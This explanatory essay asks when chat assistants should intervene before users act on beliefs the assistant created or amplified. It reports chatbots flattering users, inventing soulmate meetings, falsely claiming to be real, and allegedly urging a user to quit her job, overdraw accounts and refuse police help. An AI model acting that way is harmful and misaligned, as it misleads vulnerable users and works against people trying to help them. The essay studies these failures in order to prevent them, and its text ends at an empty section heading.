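# When a conversational assistant should intervene before costly offline actions

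## The problem and the cases that raised it

A conversational assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a computer program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Hundreds of millions of people use these programs, often for small tasks like writing a letter or finding a recipe. But some users have traveled, spent their savings, left their jobs or started companies because of something an assistant told them, or because it kept agreeing with an idea until they were sure of it. The companies that build assistants therefore have to decide when and how the program should try to get such a person to reconsider before acting.

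On 27 April 2025, Micky Small, a screenwriter in southern California, was about to drive to a beach southeast of Santa Barbara, where she expected to meet her future wife at sunset. ChatGPT had given her the date and the place, according to Bond's (2026) report for the American broadcaster NPR, *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her*. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* gives the woman's name as Aven and describes her as a fellow writer, but she did not exist.

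ChatGPT had helped form the belief Small was about to act on, so it was hardly a neutral adviser. Anything that went wrong would happen at the beach, where the program would have only the information she chose to type. It might be able to send only one more reply before she put the phone away and left.

A costly offline action is a step the user takes outside the conversation that puts money, work, relationships or safety at stake and is hard to undo. An intervention is anything the assistant or its operator does to make the user reconsider or delay, from a plain correction to contacting another person.

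### How a chatbot comes to confirm a false belief

An assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The developer then has people rate the model's replies, or choose the better of two, and trains it further toward the kind of reply they preferred. Raters cannot always check whether an answer is true, and most people enjoy agreement, so the model learns some flattery along with helpfulness. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

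OpenAI faced this problem publicly in late April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and soon withdrew it as too sycophantic. Some users liked the flattery. People interviewed for AFP's *I applied to be pope* compared the chatbot's praise to hits from a drug. One of them, a former prison officer in Canada named Tom Millar, had spent his savings on things like a $10,000 telescope while ChatGPT praised his theories of the universe. When OpenAI introduced a less flattering model, he found a way to switch back to the old one. The April update cannot be the only cause, because Small's trouble began before its release and continued for weeks after its withdrawal.

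Sycophancy in a single answer does limited damage. The larger risk is a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which the user and chatbot keep agreeing with each other until the user is sure of something false and often grandiose or paranoid. The user suggests an idea, the chatbot approves and adds detail, and the user returns with a bolder version, which the chatbot also approves. Small later told Bond that the chatbot had reflected back what she wanted to hear and expanded on it. Because of this expansion, the user ends up with beliefs that neither side stated at the start.

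The press often calls such episodes "AI psychosis". The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* applies the term both to people who develop delusions in association with heavy chatbot use and to people whose existing delusions deepen, and notes that it is not a clinical diagnosis. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, object that a colloquial label covers too many different experiences. One person they quote came to think that the Tao was speaking to them directly, and added, "then I had a job I needed to be doing." People with a belief of that kind think they have been told to do something, which is why some spirals end with them setting out on a journey or quitting a job.

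Long conversations make all this worse because the model bases each reply on the conversation so far, or as much of it as fits in its input. After several hundred messages in which a character called Solara has discussed the user's past lives, the most likely next message is another one from Solara. Small was soon spending more than ten hours a day in such conversations, and Millar up to sixteen.

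Many assistants now have a memory feature that carries notes or passages from earlier chats into new ones, so a user who opens a new chat to get a second opinion may receive the first opinion again. Memory could also help, because weeks of chat history give an assistant the kind of evidence that would alarm a friend, such as growing certainty, lost sleep, or a plan that started as a joke and now has a date.

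### Travel: the soulmate at the beach

Small had been using ChatGPT to outline screenplays. In the spring of 2025, by her account, it began, unprompted, to describe itself as her scribe through many lifetimes. It wrote that she was 42,000 years old and had known her soulmate in 87 earlier lives. Small already believed in past lives, but she told Bond that she had never asked for role play, that she found the first messages absurd, and that she asked repeatedly whether any of it was real. The chatbot never withdrew its claims. The evidence for these early weeks is Small's own recollection, but NPR saw transcripts for the appointments that followed.

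The first appointment was at a bench on the Carpinteria bluffs. Small checked the spot beforehand and found no bench, which was evidence from outside the chat against the story. ChatGPT said it had got the location slightly wrong and moved the meeting to a city beach a mile away. On the evening of the meeting, she stood by the lifeguard station in the cold and kept checking her phone, while the chatbot urged her to be patient. She gave up half an hour after sunset.

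Back in her car, Small asked ChatGPT what had happened. It dropped the Solara character and replied that if it had led her to believe that something would happen in real life, that was not true, and it was sorry. Then it resumed the character and gave the excuse that the soulmate was not ready. Over the following weeks, the chatbot set a new appointment at a Los Angeles bookstore on 24 May at 3:14 p.m. Small went, and again nobody came. When she confronted the chatbot, it conceded, "I led you there twice."

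The two trips cost Small little money, but she lost two months to the story and then worked through panic and grief with a therapist. A drive to a nearby beach is barely a costly offline action by the definition above. The case is still instructive because the openings for an intervention are easy to find. The last good one before the first trip was the missing bench, and the last before the second was the apology in the car. ChatGPT had already produced the right message in that apology, and intervening would only have required keeping to it for the next four weeks.

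A similar trip ended in the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man with a cognitive impairment. He had exchanged romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona. According to Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025), which drew on transcripts from his family, the persona repeatedly told him she was real, invited him to her apartment and gave him an address. The Daily Beast's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured to Meeting by Flirty Meta AI* quotes one of the last messages: "Should I open the door in a hug or a kiss, Bu?!" He hurried out in the dark with a suitcase to catch a train to New York, fell near a parking lot and injured his head and neck. The AI Incident Database (2025) dates the fall to 25 March 2025, and he died three days later.

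The last chance to intervene was the message that gave the address. The chatbot did not need to judge the user's state of mind, because telling him that he was talking to a chatbot would have removed his reason for the journey. Meta's rules did not require that disclosure. Reuters obtained an internal policy document of more than 200 pages and found no restriction on bots claiming to be real people or proposing meetings in real life. Chats did open with a disclaimer that information might be inaccurate, but it did not make clear that nobody lived at the address. Meta declined to comment on the death.

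### Spending and founding a company: the app for Eva

Dennis Biesma, a Dutch IT worker and author, asked ChatGPT to play the main character of his latest book, a psychological thriller. He was also using AI tools to make images, videos and songs about her, hoping to sell more copies. One night the chatbot's tone changed, and it wrote, in transcripts seen by AFP, that it was surprised by "a feeling of that spark-like consciousness". Through the first half of 2025, after his wife had gone to bed, Biesma lay on the couch and talked to the character, now called Eva, for up to five hours a night.

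He gave up his freelance work and hired two developers to build an app that would share Eva with the world. When his wife asked him not to talk about the chatbot or the app at a social event, he felt betrayed. He was then involuntarily admitted to a psychiatric hospital twice. During the first stay, the hospital let him keep using ChatGPT, and he filed for divorce while he was there. He began to have doubts only during the second, much longer stay. Once home, he attempted suicide and spent three days in a coma. When AFP spoke to him, he was slowly recovering and faced selling the family home to cover his debts.

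It is uncertain how much of this ChatGPT caused. Biesma had no history of mental illness, but doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. He doubts the diagnosis because the condition usually appears earlier in life. If the doctors are right, a manic episode may have driven both the late-night conversations and the spending, and the chatbot may have worsened an episode that had already begun. AFP also did not report what Eva wrote about the business itself, rather than about her own awakening.

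Neither doubt matters very much for the timing of an intervention. The last good moment came before Biesma gave up his clients and took on the developers, because until then he could have dropped the project and lost only some sleep. A reality-check prompt asks the user to test a belief against evidence from outside the conversation before acting on it. The obvious one here was to suggest that he show the idea to some possible customers while he still had his freelance income. That would have been sensible advice even if he was perfectly well.

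### Quitting a job: Madden's complaint

The fourth case comes from a lawsuit, and no court has yet established its facts. Hannah Madden, an account manager at a technology company, started using ChatGPT for work in 2024 and by June 2025 was asking it about spirituality in her free time, according to Creative Collaboration's *Lawsuits allege ChatGPT led to suicide, psychosis* (2025), a repost of a news article about the filing. She alleges that the chatbot began writing in the voice of divine beings. Her lawyers' summary, Tech Justice Law's *Madden v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, adds that it convinced her that her friends were not real and that she was not human.

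Madden alleges that ChatGPT then pushed her to quit her job and, after she did, encouraged her to overdraw her bank account and max out her credit cards. It allegedly wrote that her "debt would be wiped out by divine forces" and, in another message, "You're not in deficit. You're in realignment." When police came to her home, the chatbot allegedly advised her to refuse their help. She ended up in involuntary psychiatric care and came out deep in debt.

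Madden sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 6 November 2025, claiming defective and negligent design, failure to warn and unfair business practices. Hers was one of seven suits the same lawyers filed that day. Another plaintiff, Allan Brooks, had asked ChatGPT everyday questions for a couple of years, according to NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). On 3 February 2026 the Superior Court of California (2026) combined Madden's case with similar ones in a single proceeding. The order is procedural and has no bearing on whether the allegations are true. Madden's lawyers also selected the chatbot quotations from what must be a far longer record.

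If the account is accurate, her losses came from a series of steps, whereas Biesma's followed from a couple of large decisions. There was a last chance to intervene before the resignation, before the first overdraft, before each further card, and when the police were at the door. Intervening before the resignation would have helped most, since a salary would have limited the later losses, but an assistant that had stayed silent then could still have saved her a good deal of money a week later. The alleged advice about the police is the gravest item in the complaint because it worked against people who had noticed that something was wrong and had come to help.

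### Silence and interference

All four cases date from 2025, and the products have changed since. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. The company told AFP that GPT-5, released in August 2025, had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its mental health standards by 65 to 80 percent. Etienne Brisson, who founded an online support group for people coming out of spirals, said new cases were still emerging and more of them now involved Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

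All four cases illustrate a miss, in which an assistant fails to intervene before a ruinous step, and in each the chatbot did something worse than keep silent. The opposite error is a false alarm, in which an assistant intervenes against a sound plan. False alarms leave few traces because abandoned plans, such as a bakery that never opened, rarely make the news. The four cases are therefore not enough to show that an assistant should speak up whenever a user announces something drastic.

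Unnecessary warnings can also do harm. A person with an unusual but well-considered plan has a right to carry it out without a lecture, and may lose a real opportunity if a warning makes them hesitate. Users who feel that the assistant treats them as deluded can also switch to another model, as Millar did when he went back to the older one, and that model will not warn them the next time they need it.

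An assistant also can't tell the cases apart by the actions alone. People drive to beaches every weekend to meet someone they know only through messages, and most of the people they go to meet are real. Others resign from steady jobs for religious reasons and never regret it. A rule that stopped every freelancer who drops his clients and hires two developers would have stopped Biesma, but it would also have stopped a good share of the people who have started small software companies.

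## Beliefs that came from the model, and the duty to correct them

A model-originated belief is one the user holds because the assistant introduced it, or because the assistant repeatedly confirmed a suspicion until the user was convinced. The assistant may be able to identify such a belief from the conversation, which records what it contributed, but not from the plan alone. When a plan rests on a model-originated belief, warning the user involves retracting something the assistant said, whereas in other cases it only involves giving advice about someone else's idea.

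### Four ways to arrive at the same belief

Suppose a man is about to put his savings into a café on a quiet street because he is sure the street will soon be busy. He could have come to that belief in four ways:

- The assistant invented it. It told him that the council had approved a tram stop outside the door, and the council had done no such thing.
- The assistant amplified it. He wondered whether the area was on the way up, the assistant agreed, and after three weeks of agreement he was certain.
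- The assistant selected the evidence. It told him that rents had risen and that the bakery next door was doing well, both true, and left out the three shops that closed last year.
- He arrived convinced. His brother had talked him into it, and he only wanted help with the lease.

A chatbot invented Micky Small's soulmate, and Meta's chatbot invented the address it gave Thongbue Wongbandue. ChatGPT seems to have amplified Tom Millar's theories of the universe rather than invented them, since he brought them to it himself. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has found that validating a user's belief is more common than fabricating one.

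One test of origin is whether the user would believe the claim if the conversation had never happened. The test works well in clear cases: without the assistant, the user would not believe in the tram stop but would still have his brother's advice. It works badly when the assistant amplified a belief the user already held, because a hopeful man might have talked himself into the café anyway, or been persuaded by an online forum. Dennis Biesma's case has this difficulty, since a manic episode might have produced some grand project without any chatbot.

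The test also doesn't specify what to compare the conversation with. The man might have been just as sure if he had never asked anyone, and much less sure if he had asked an assistant that argued back. The second comparison seems fairer for judging an assistant, because he did ask and was going to get some answer.

Another test is to search the transcript for who stated the belief first. A program can do this, and it immediately traces the tram stop to the assistant. But the man was the first to mention that the area might be on the way up, so the test counts him as the source of a conviction when he had only asked a question. In the selection case, he was the first to state the conclusion, though the assistant had supplied every fact, and no sentence in the transcript is false. Memory features cause a further error. If he got the idea from one chat on Monday and repeats it in a new chat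 on Tuesday, Tuesday's transcript makes it look as if he was already convinced when he arrived.

Both tests work better when applied to the specific claim the action depends on, rather than to the user's whole outlook. Small believed in past lives before she used ChatGPT, so someone who looked for the origin of her spirituality would conclude that ChatGPT was not responsible. But she drove to the beach because of a date, a place and a person that all came from ChatGPT.

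### How agreement turns into certainty

An assistant can mislead someone by agreeing with them, as well as by inventing a tram stop. The effect of agreement is harder to explain, since a sensible person knows not to put much weight on flattery. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modeled this process mathematically in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They deliberately made the user a perfect reasoner, because if even she can spiral, gullibility can't be the whole explanation.

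The user is unsure about one yes-or-no fact, for example whether vaccines are safe. In the model's world they are, but she starts at 50 percent. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, drawn at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 60 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she voices that opinion six times in ten.
2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence, like two headlines from the day's news. Because vaccines are safe, each headline is reassuring with probability 3/5 and alarming with probability 2/5. If they were dangerous, the probabilities would be reversed.
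3. The bot reports one headline. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply is whichever headline will most strengthen the opinion she has just voiced, even if the bot has to make it up. The chance that any given reply is sycophantic is a fixed number, π.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the bot is impartial.

Suppose a user who thinks vaccines are as likely to be dangerous as safe mentions a doubt about the flu shot, and the bot reports an alarming headline. The probability of this headline is 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe. Bayes' rule multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by the ratio of those probabilities, 1.5, which raises her confidence from 50 to 60 percent. A second alarming headline raises it to 69 percent and a third to 77. Each reassuring headline cancels one alarming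 one, so she passes 99 percent once alarming headlines outnumber reassuring ones by twelve. Chandra and colleagues call that a catastrophic spiral, because someone so sure might act on the belief, for instance by canceling a vaccination.

An impartial bot will almost never lead her to believe that vaccines are dangerous, since 60 percent of what it reports is reassuring. A sycophantic bot always answers a doubt with something alarming. This makes her more doubtful and so more likely to voice a doubt in the next round, and the cycle repeats. The bot has no goal of persuading her that vaccines are dangerous. If she had happened to start with a trusting remark, the same rule would have pushed her toward the truth.

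The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with no sycophancy, but half the conversations ended in one when every reply was sycophantic. Even π = 0.1 raised the rate significantly, and the paper cites measurements that put real models between 0.5 and 0.7. A bot that made up headlines at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled some users, but fewer at every level, so agreeing with users does harm beyond that of the false claims themselves.

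One possible fix is to limit the bot to true statements, so that it can only choose between the two real headlines. After the user voices a doubt, she hears an alarming headline if at least one of the two is alarming, which has probability 1 − (3/5)², or 64 percent, compared with 40 percent from an impartial bot. After a trusting remark, she hears one only if both are alarming, which happens 16 percent of the time. If she is equally likely to voice doubt or trust, the average is 40 percent, the same as with an impartial bot. But alarming headlines become more likely as her doubt grows. With these numbers and a bot that always flatters, once she is about 71 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, the next headline is more likely than not to alarm her. Three alarming headlines at the start are enough to make her that sure, even though all are true. In the simulations, the truthful bot caused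 fewer spirals than the lying one, but the rate still rose with π.

The other possible fix is to warn the user that the bot may flatter her. She doesn't know how often it does (π), so she estimates π and the fact about vaccines together. Catastrophic spirals became much rarer, but for π between 0.1 and 0.5 they were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot. Above 0.5 the rate fell, because users can more easily recognize flattery when a bot agrees with everything. When the user was warned and the bot was also limited to true statements, the rate stayed above the impartial-bot baseline from π = 0.2 upward. For a warned user, a flattering bot that told the truth was more dangerous than one that lied, probably because well-chosen truths are harder to recognize as flattery.

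The warned user still faces a small risk. If she reasons perfectly and has a correct picture of the bot, probability theory limits how often she can end up 99 percent sure of something false to about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thinks possible. As Chandra and colleagues point out, that is still a great many people if a billion use the product.

Real people are not perfect reasoners. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, one of the plaintiffs who sued alongside Hannah Madden, both eventually suspected their chatbots of flattery but kept spiraling.

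In other ways the model makes the user too easy to mislead. She hears only from the bot, and she starts out undecided. Someone who initially gave an idea a 1 percent chance would need a lead of 23 headlines rather than 12, and would hardly ever voice the idea to begin with. The model therefore fits the café case better than the case of the screenwriter who believed she was 42,000 years old.

### Evidence from experiments and chat logs

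In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) used quarrels to test whether affirming replies have this effect on real people. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases.

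In one experiment, 804 people read a quarrel of this kind, imagined themselves as the writer, and saw either an affirming reply or a critical one. Those who saw the affirming reply rated themselves as about two points more in the right on a seven-point scale. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who had the affirming version rated themselves as about one point more in the right (a 25 percent difference) and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair things.

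By the time the study appeared in *Science* in 2026, it had more than 2,400 participants. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants rated the affirming and the critical chatbots as equally objective. This is a problem for any plan that relies on users to notice flattery. The affirming replies seldom said outright that the user was right. When someone asked about having pretended to be unemployed for two years to a girlfriend, the reply called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a sincere motive.

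The experiments compare two chatbots, so part of the gap may exist because the critical one lowered people's confidence. That hardly matters for deciding whether a belief came from the model, because an assistant that argues back seemed the fairer comparison above. A more serious limit is that the live conversations were about fairly minor conflicts, and the researchers measured intentions straight afterwards rather than actions such as resigning. The affirming chatbot also mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often. It could make people surer of themselves through what it leaves out, much as the man with the café never hears about the three closed shops.

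The best evidence on conversations that lasted weeks comes from *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026). Nineteen people who had been through severe episodes donated their chat logs, which contained 390,447 messages. A language model labeled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. About 15 percent of the users' messages did, and about 29 percent of the chatbots'. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that uses all the earlier messages to predict whether the next one will endorse a delusion, with the effect of each earlier message fading over time. This let them estimate four channels of influence separately.

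| Channel | Immediate strength | Half-life, in turns | Average accumulated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths and accumulated effects are in log-odds, where each added unit multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. A delusional message from the user sharply raises the odds of a delusional reply from the chatbot, but this effect is mostly gone two turns later. The chatbot's effect on the user is weaker and lasts longer. The largest accumulated effect by far is that of the chatbot's own earlier messages on its later ones. In about a quarter of chatbot messages, this effect alone had multiplied the odds of a delusional reply by more than seven. Users' own earlier messages had raised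 their odds that much in fewer than 3 percent of their messages.

So correctly identifying who first raised an idea can still mislead, because the user may well have raised it and the chatbot's own text may then have sustained it for weeks. The finding also fits ChatGPT's quick return to the Solara character after its apology to Small.

When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from their model, it predicted the chat logs much less accurately. This counts against the view that chatbots merely echo delusions that would have run the same course anyway. It does not prove causation, because an illness that worsened over several days could make both sides' messages more delusional in a similar order. Running an experiment that could settle the matter would be unethical. The labels are also rough, since human raters judged that about a third of the user messages the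 program flagged were not delusional.

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) also found influence in both directions in 300 simulated chats about a worrying incident at work, but a copy of GPT-4o-mini played the user. Overall, the evidence is strong enough to reject the idea that everything comes from the user, but not to attribute a specific share of a given belief, such as 60 percent, to the chatbot.

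### The duty to correct

If the person who told the café owner about the tram stop learns there won't be one, they have a duty to tell him, whereas a stranger who overhears him talking about it may keep quiet. Most people would judge the two differently, even though the same savings are at stake.

American courts draw a similar line. In *Domagala v. Rolland* (2011), the Minnesota Supreme Court considered a man who shook the bucket of a skid loader, a small construction vehicle, while it hung from a single pin. Because his own conduct had created the danger, he owed reasonable care to the man who was hurt, which could include a warning. The court contrasted him with a boat owner who anchored in shallow water and didn't warn a guest, who dived in and was left quadriplegic. The owner had no duty to warn because anchoring a boat does not create that risk.

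The clearest version of the rule for statements is section 551(2)(c) of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Under this section, a party to a business transaction who made a statement in good faith, and then learns something that makes it untrue or misleading, must take reasonable care to tell the other party before the deal is complete. The Restatements summarize American common law, and courts often follow them but don't have to.

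In *Mammas v. Oro Valley Townhouses, Inc.* (1981), the Arizona Court of Appeals applied the rule to a couple from Chicago who had ordered a house in Tucson. The sales literature gave its living area as 2,089 square feet. Within weeks a sales agent discovered that the true figure was 1,793, and new brochures soon replaced the old ones, but nobody told the couple. They moved to Arizona, as they had already planned to, ordered a fireplace, bought carpet and appliances, and found out in December when they measured the rooms. Although the original mistake was only negligent, the court held that the silence afterwards could be fraud. It quoted the Restatement's comment that someone who keeps silent in this way is "morally and legally" in the same position as if he had lied at the start.

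Without the commercial setting, the argument for assistants runs as follows:

1. The assistant told the user something, or kept confirming it, and it is false or misleading.
2. The user is about to take a costly offline action that depends on it.
3. The assistant or its operator has information showing that the claim is false or unsupported, and the conversation shows that the user is relying on it.
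4. Anyone whose statement another person relies on must correct it, on learning that it is untrue or misleading, before that person acts.
5. Therefore the operator, through the assistant, must correct the claim before the user acts.

The fourth premise is the main moral claim, and I think few people would reject it for human speakers. Most real cases will depend on whether the third premise holds. In Small's case it held before the second trip, if not earlier, because ChatGPT's apology was in the transcript.

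The assistant's duty depends on where the belief came from. If the assistant invented a claim, it has to withdraw it. If it presented only some of the facts, it should supply what it left out, and section 551(2)(b) has a similar rule for half-truths. Amplification is harder to correct because there may be no single sentence to retract, but the assistant can still admit that it agreed many times without checking anything, so its agreement was never evidence. If the user arrived convinced, the assistant has nothing of its own to correct, and any reason to speak up must come from elsewhere, such as soft paternalism, which permits interference only to make sure that a choice is informed and voluntary.

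Forecasts need separate treatment. The Inquirer's *Duty to correct vs duty to update* describes a 1995 case about company disclosures in which a federal appeals court distinguished a duty to correct statements that were wrong when made from a duty to update predictions that later events overturn. If the council really had approved the tram stop and canceled it a month later, the assistant's statement would have been true when it was made. Asking the assistant to check again when the man comes back for help with the lease is much less demanding than asking it to follow local politics for everyone it has ever advised.

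Fiction is a harder case. Biesma asked ChatGPT to play a character from his novel, and a line spoken in character is not a false statement. But when a user starts hiring developers because he believes the character has awakened, he is treating the fiction as fact. The assistant's duty to correct him begins once the conversation shows this, because the earlier lines have become misleading.

This does not settle how a court would rule. Section 551 covers financial loss, but only between the parties to a business transaction, and a user who resigns is dealing with an employer rather than with OpenAI. It also requires actual knowledge. The Texas Court of Appeals, in *CLC Roofing, Inc. v. E.G. Helzer*, cleared a salesman partly because he could not have concealed facts he did not know, and partly because he learned others only after the sale.

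Section 321 of the same Restatement is wider in one respect, because it applies to anyone who "realizes or should realize" that an earlier act has created an unreasonable risk, even if the act seemed harmless at the time. But it covers only physical harm, and the Minnesota Supreme Court declined to adopt it, noting that other courts had found it vague. Neither section covers someone who lost only money to an operator that should have known but didn't.

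A newer version of the rule, section 39 of the Third Restatement, covers only physical harm of a type characteristic of the original conduct. Nora Freeman Engstrom, reviewing research on it for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, reports that 32 US jurisdictions have adopted some form of this continuing-risk rule and that courts rarely use it. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a man takes a friend to a basketball game and the friend falls down the stairs. The man owes him no duty under this rule, because a fall is not a characteristic risk of taking someone to a game. Meta could compare Wongbandue's fall near a parking lot to that one. His family could answer that a fall is to be expected when a false invitation sends an impaired man of 76 hurrying out in the dark with a suitcase. I find the family's argument better, but a court could go either way.

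### Does it matter who started it?

The café owner loses the same savings whether the assistant or his brother misled him. If an assistant exists to protect people from ruin, it seems arbitrary for it to care more about ruin it helped cause. This argument is right about the size of the harm, and when a user's life is in danger, where the belief came from should make almost no difference to whether the assistant speaks.

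Below that level, it does matter whether the belief came from the assistant. An assistant that warns a user against his brother's idea is setting its own judgment against the user's. If it tells him that it made up the tram stop, it only restores the evidence he would have had without the error, and he can still sign the lease. He has lost very little if his plan was sound on other grounds. An assistant can therefore correct its own errors at a much lower level of risk than would justify questioning a plan that came from someone else.

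The correction also has to be true, and models retract claims too easily. Dohnány and colleagues note that chatbots tend to reverse their positions when a user pushes back. When Small confronted ChatGPT, it wrote that it had led her there twice, but it may only have been agreeing with her because she was angry, as it had agreed with her earlier when she was hopeful. An apology by itself is weak evidence that the model was wrong, much weaker than the missing bench.

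The duty to correct a false belief can fall on the people who supply a language model, even if the model itself can't owe anyone anything. A model makes no promises and may have no beliefs, so perhaps it can't take back what it never asserted. The sales literature for the Tucson house had no duties either, but the people who gave it to the buyers did. The law treats products in much the same way. Engstrom's review mentions a limited duty on sellers to warn customers when a product that seemed safe turns out to carry a significant risk.

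The stronger form of this objection is that the agent in Tucson knew about the 1,793 square feet, whereas no OpenAI employee knew that a woman was driving to a beach. That might excuse the company for the first few weeks after a product comes out, but it is a poor excuse once the company knows that its product does this to some users and has the conversations on its own servers. The "should realize" standard in section 321 seems the better moral standard here, whether or not a court would apply it. It makes the operator responsible for looking for such cases, within the limits of privacy and of what a detector can find.

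The duty to correct a belief remains even when the user helped create it. This answers the last objection, which is that users usually do contribute. They ask leading questions, ask for stories, come back every night and tell the chatbot to stop hedging, and in the chat logs their influence on the next reply is strong. The couple from Chicago could have measured the rooms in November, but the sellers still had to tell them. A user's share in the belief may reduce the damages the company owes afterwards, but it does little to excuse silence beforehand, when a correction takes one message and the user may be the person least able to see the need for it.

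Shared influence makes the correction harder to deliver. If a chatbot's earlier text influences its later text more than anything else does, the chatbot that wrote the false claim is badly placed to withdraw it and avoid repeating it. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether chatbots can recover after a harmful message as well as whether they avoid sending one. An operator might do better to have the correction written by a separate model that reads the transcript without continuing it. Small changes can also help. Stanford University reports that the researchers who ran the quarrel experiments found that telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" made it more critical.

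### What the attorneys general asked for

Public officials have already demanded something close to a duty to correct. On 10 December 2025, attorneys general from 42 US states and territories announced a letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists the death of a 76-year-old New Jersey resident among the tragedies that prompted it and sets a deadline of 16 January 2026 for the companies to commit to changes. The copy published by the Iowa Attorney General states that sycophantic and delusional outputs have also harmed people "without prior vulnerabilities". The letter has no legal force, but it rests on existing state laws, which, according to Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025), include duties to warn users of risks and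 to avoid marketing defective products.

The attorneys general's letter asks for conspicuous general warnings about harmful outputs. It also asks companies to "promptly, clearly, and directly notify users" who were exposed to potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs, as quoted in MediaPost's *AGs To Big Tech*. A general warning corresponds to the informed user in Chandra and colleagues' model, in which being informed helped a good deal but did not solve the problem. The individual notice is the more interesting demand because it makes the company responsible for finding the affected people.

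Exposure is a very broad trigger, however. If models side with the user in about half the cases where other people would not, then nearly everyone who has asked for personal advice has been exposed. If all of them were notified, people would soon ignore the notices, as they do cookie banners. The duty to correct is narrower, since it applies only when someone is about to act on the claim, and it calls for a more useful message. Telling the café owner that there is no record of an approved tram stop would help him decide about his lease more than a general warning that he "may have received sycophantic outputs."

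Storyboard18 (2025) compares the proposed notices to the ones companies send after a data breach. Customers can usually still change a password a month after a breach, but a user who learns a month late that the assistant had no basis for what it told her may already have resigned, and her employer may have filled the job.

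## What makes an offline action costly, and how often people follow through

How late a correction can come and still help depends on what the user is about to do. Someone who has booked a refundable flight can still back out next week, unlike someone who has resigned from a job. The definition of a costly offline action only separates costly plans from the rest. An assistant also needs to know roughly how costly a plan is to decide how much to say about it, from a passing remark to a long conversation.

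### Five properties of a costly action

Five properties allow a comparison:

- The size of the loss relative to the person's means. Losing $3,000 is an annoyance for someone with $100,000 in the bank and a missed rent payment for someone with $500. Health is part of a person's means too. Hurrying to a train in the dark was far more dangerous for Thongbue Wongbandue than it would have been for a healthy man of thirty.
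- Reversibility, or how much of the old position the person could get back, and at what price.
- The time left before commitment. For a flight this runs until free cancellation ends, and for a job until the manager reads the letter. It doesn't make the loss any larger, but it limits what anyone can still do about it.
- Who else bears the loss. A spouse or an employee may lose money over a conversation they never saw.
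- Whether the person can act in stages, so that a cheap first step tests the belief before the rest of the money goes.

The table shows ratings for four plans, where 0 means little cause for concern and 2 means a lot. A woman is flying to another city tonight to spend the weekend with a man she knows only from messages. A retired man wants to buy a camper van with $15,000 of the $20,000 he and his wife have saved, and the seller wants the money tomorrow. An office worker intends to resign at the end of next week. The man with the café will sign a five-year lease in a month. The office worker appears twice in the table, once with six months' living costs in the bank and once with no savings.

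| | Weekend trip | Camper van | Resignation, six months' savings | Resignation, no savings | Café lease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large for this person | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Hard to reverse | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Little time left | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Others bear the loss | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Hard to do in stages | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

These scores are rough judgments, and adding up the columns would be a mistake. The van and the café would tie at 6, although the retired man has one day to decide on the van and the café owner has a month. The trip would score lowest, at 3, yet Wongbandue's trip to meet someone from a chat ended in his death. The separate scores are more useful because the assistant can use them to decide what to say. The café could ruin its owner, but he has time to try a weekend stall on the street first, so the assistant could suggest that. It could also suggest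 that the retired man rent a similar van for a week.

The two resignations differ in four of the five rows. Suppose the office worker spends $3,000 a month and needs four months to find another job. She gives up the same wages either way. If she has $18,000 saved, she starts the new job with $6,000 left, but if she has nothing saved, she owes $12,000 plus interest by then, or she has stopped paying rent and her roommate has had to cover it. Without savings, she may also have to take the first job offered, and a bad job at lower pay can cost her more over the years than the four months did. She would also need savings to afford an unpaid month off to try out whatever she is leaving for.

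Savings also affect how long a correction stays useful. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells both women that freelance work is plentiful in their field, then corrects itself three weeks after they resign. The woman with savings still has about five months to look for other work, while the other is already behind on the rent. An assistant that knows only that a user is about to resign therefore can't tell much about how costly that would be, and could learn a good deal by asking how long the user's money would last.

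### How often people follow an assistant's advice

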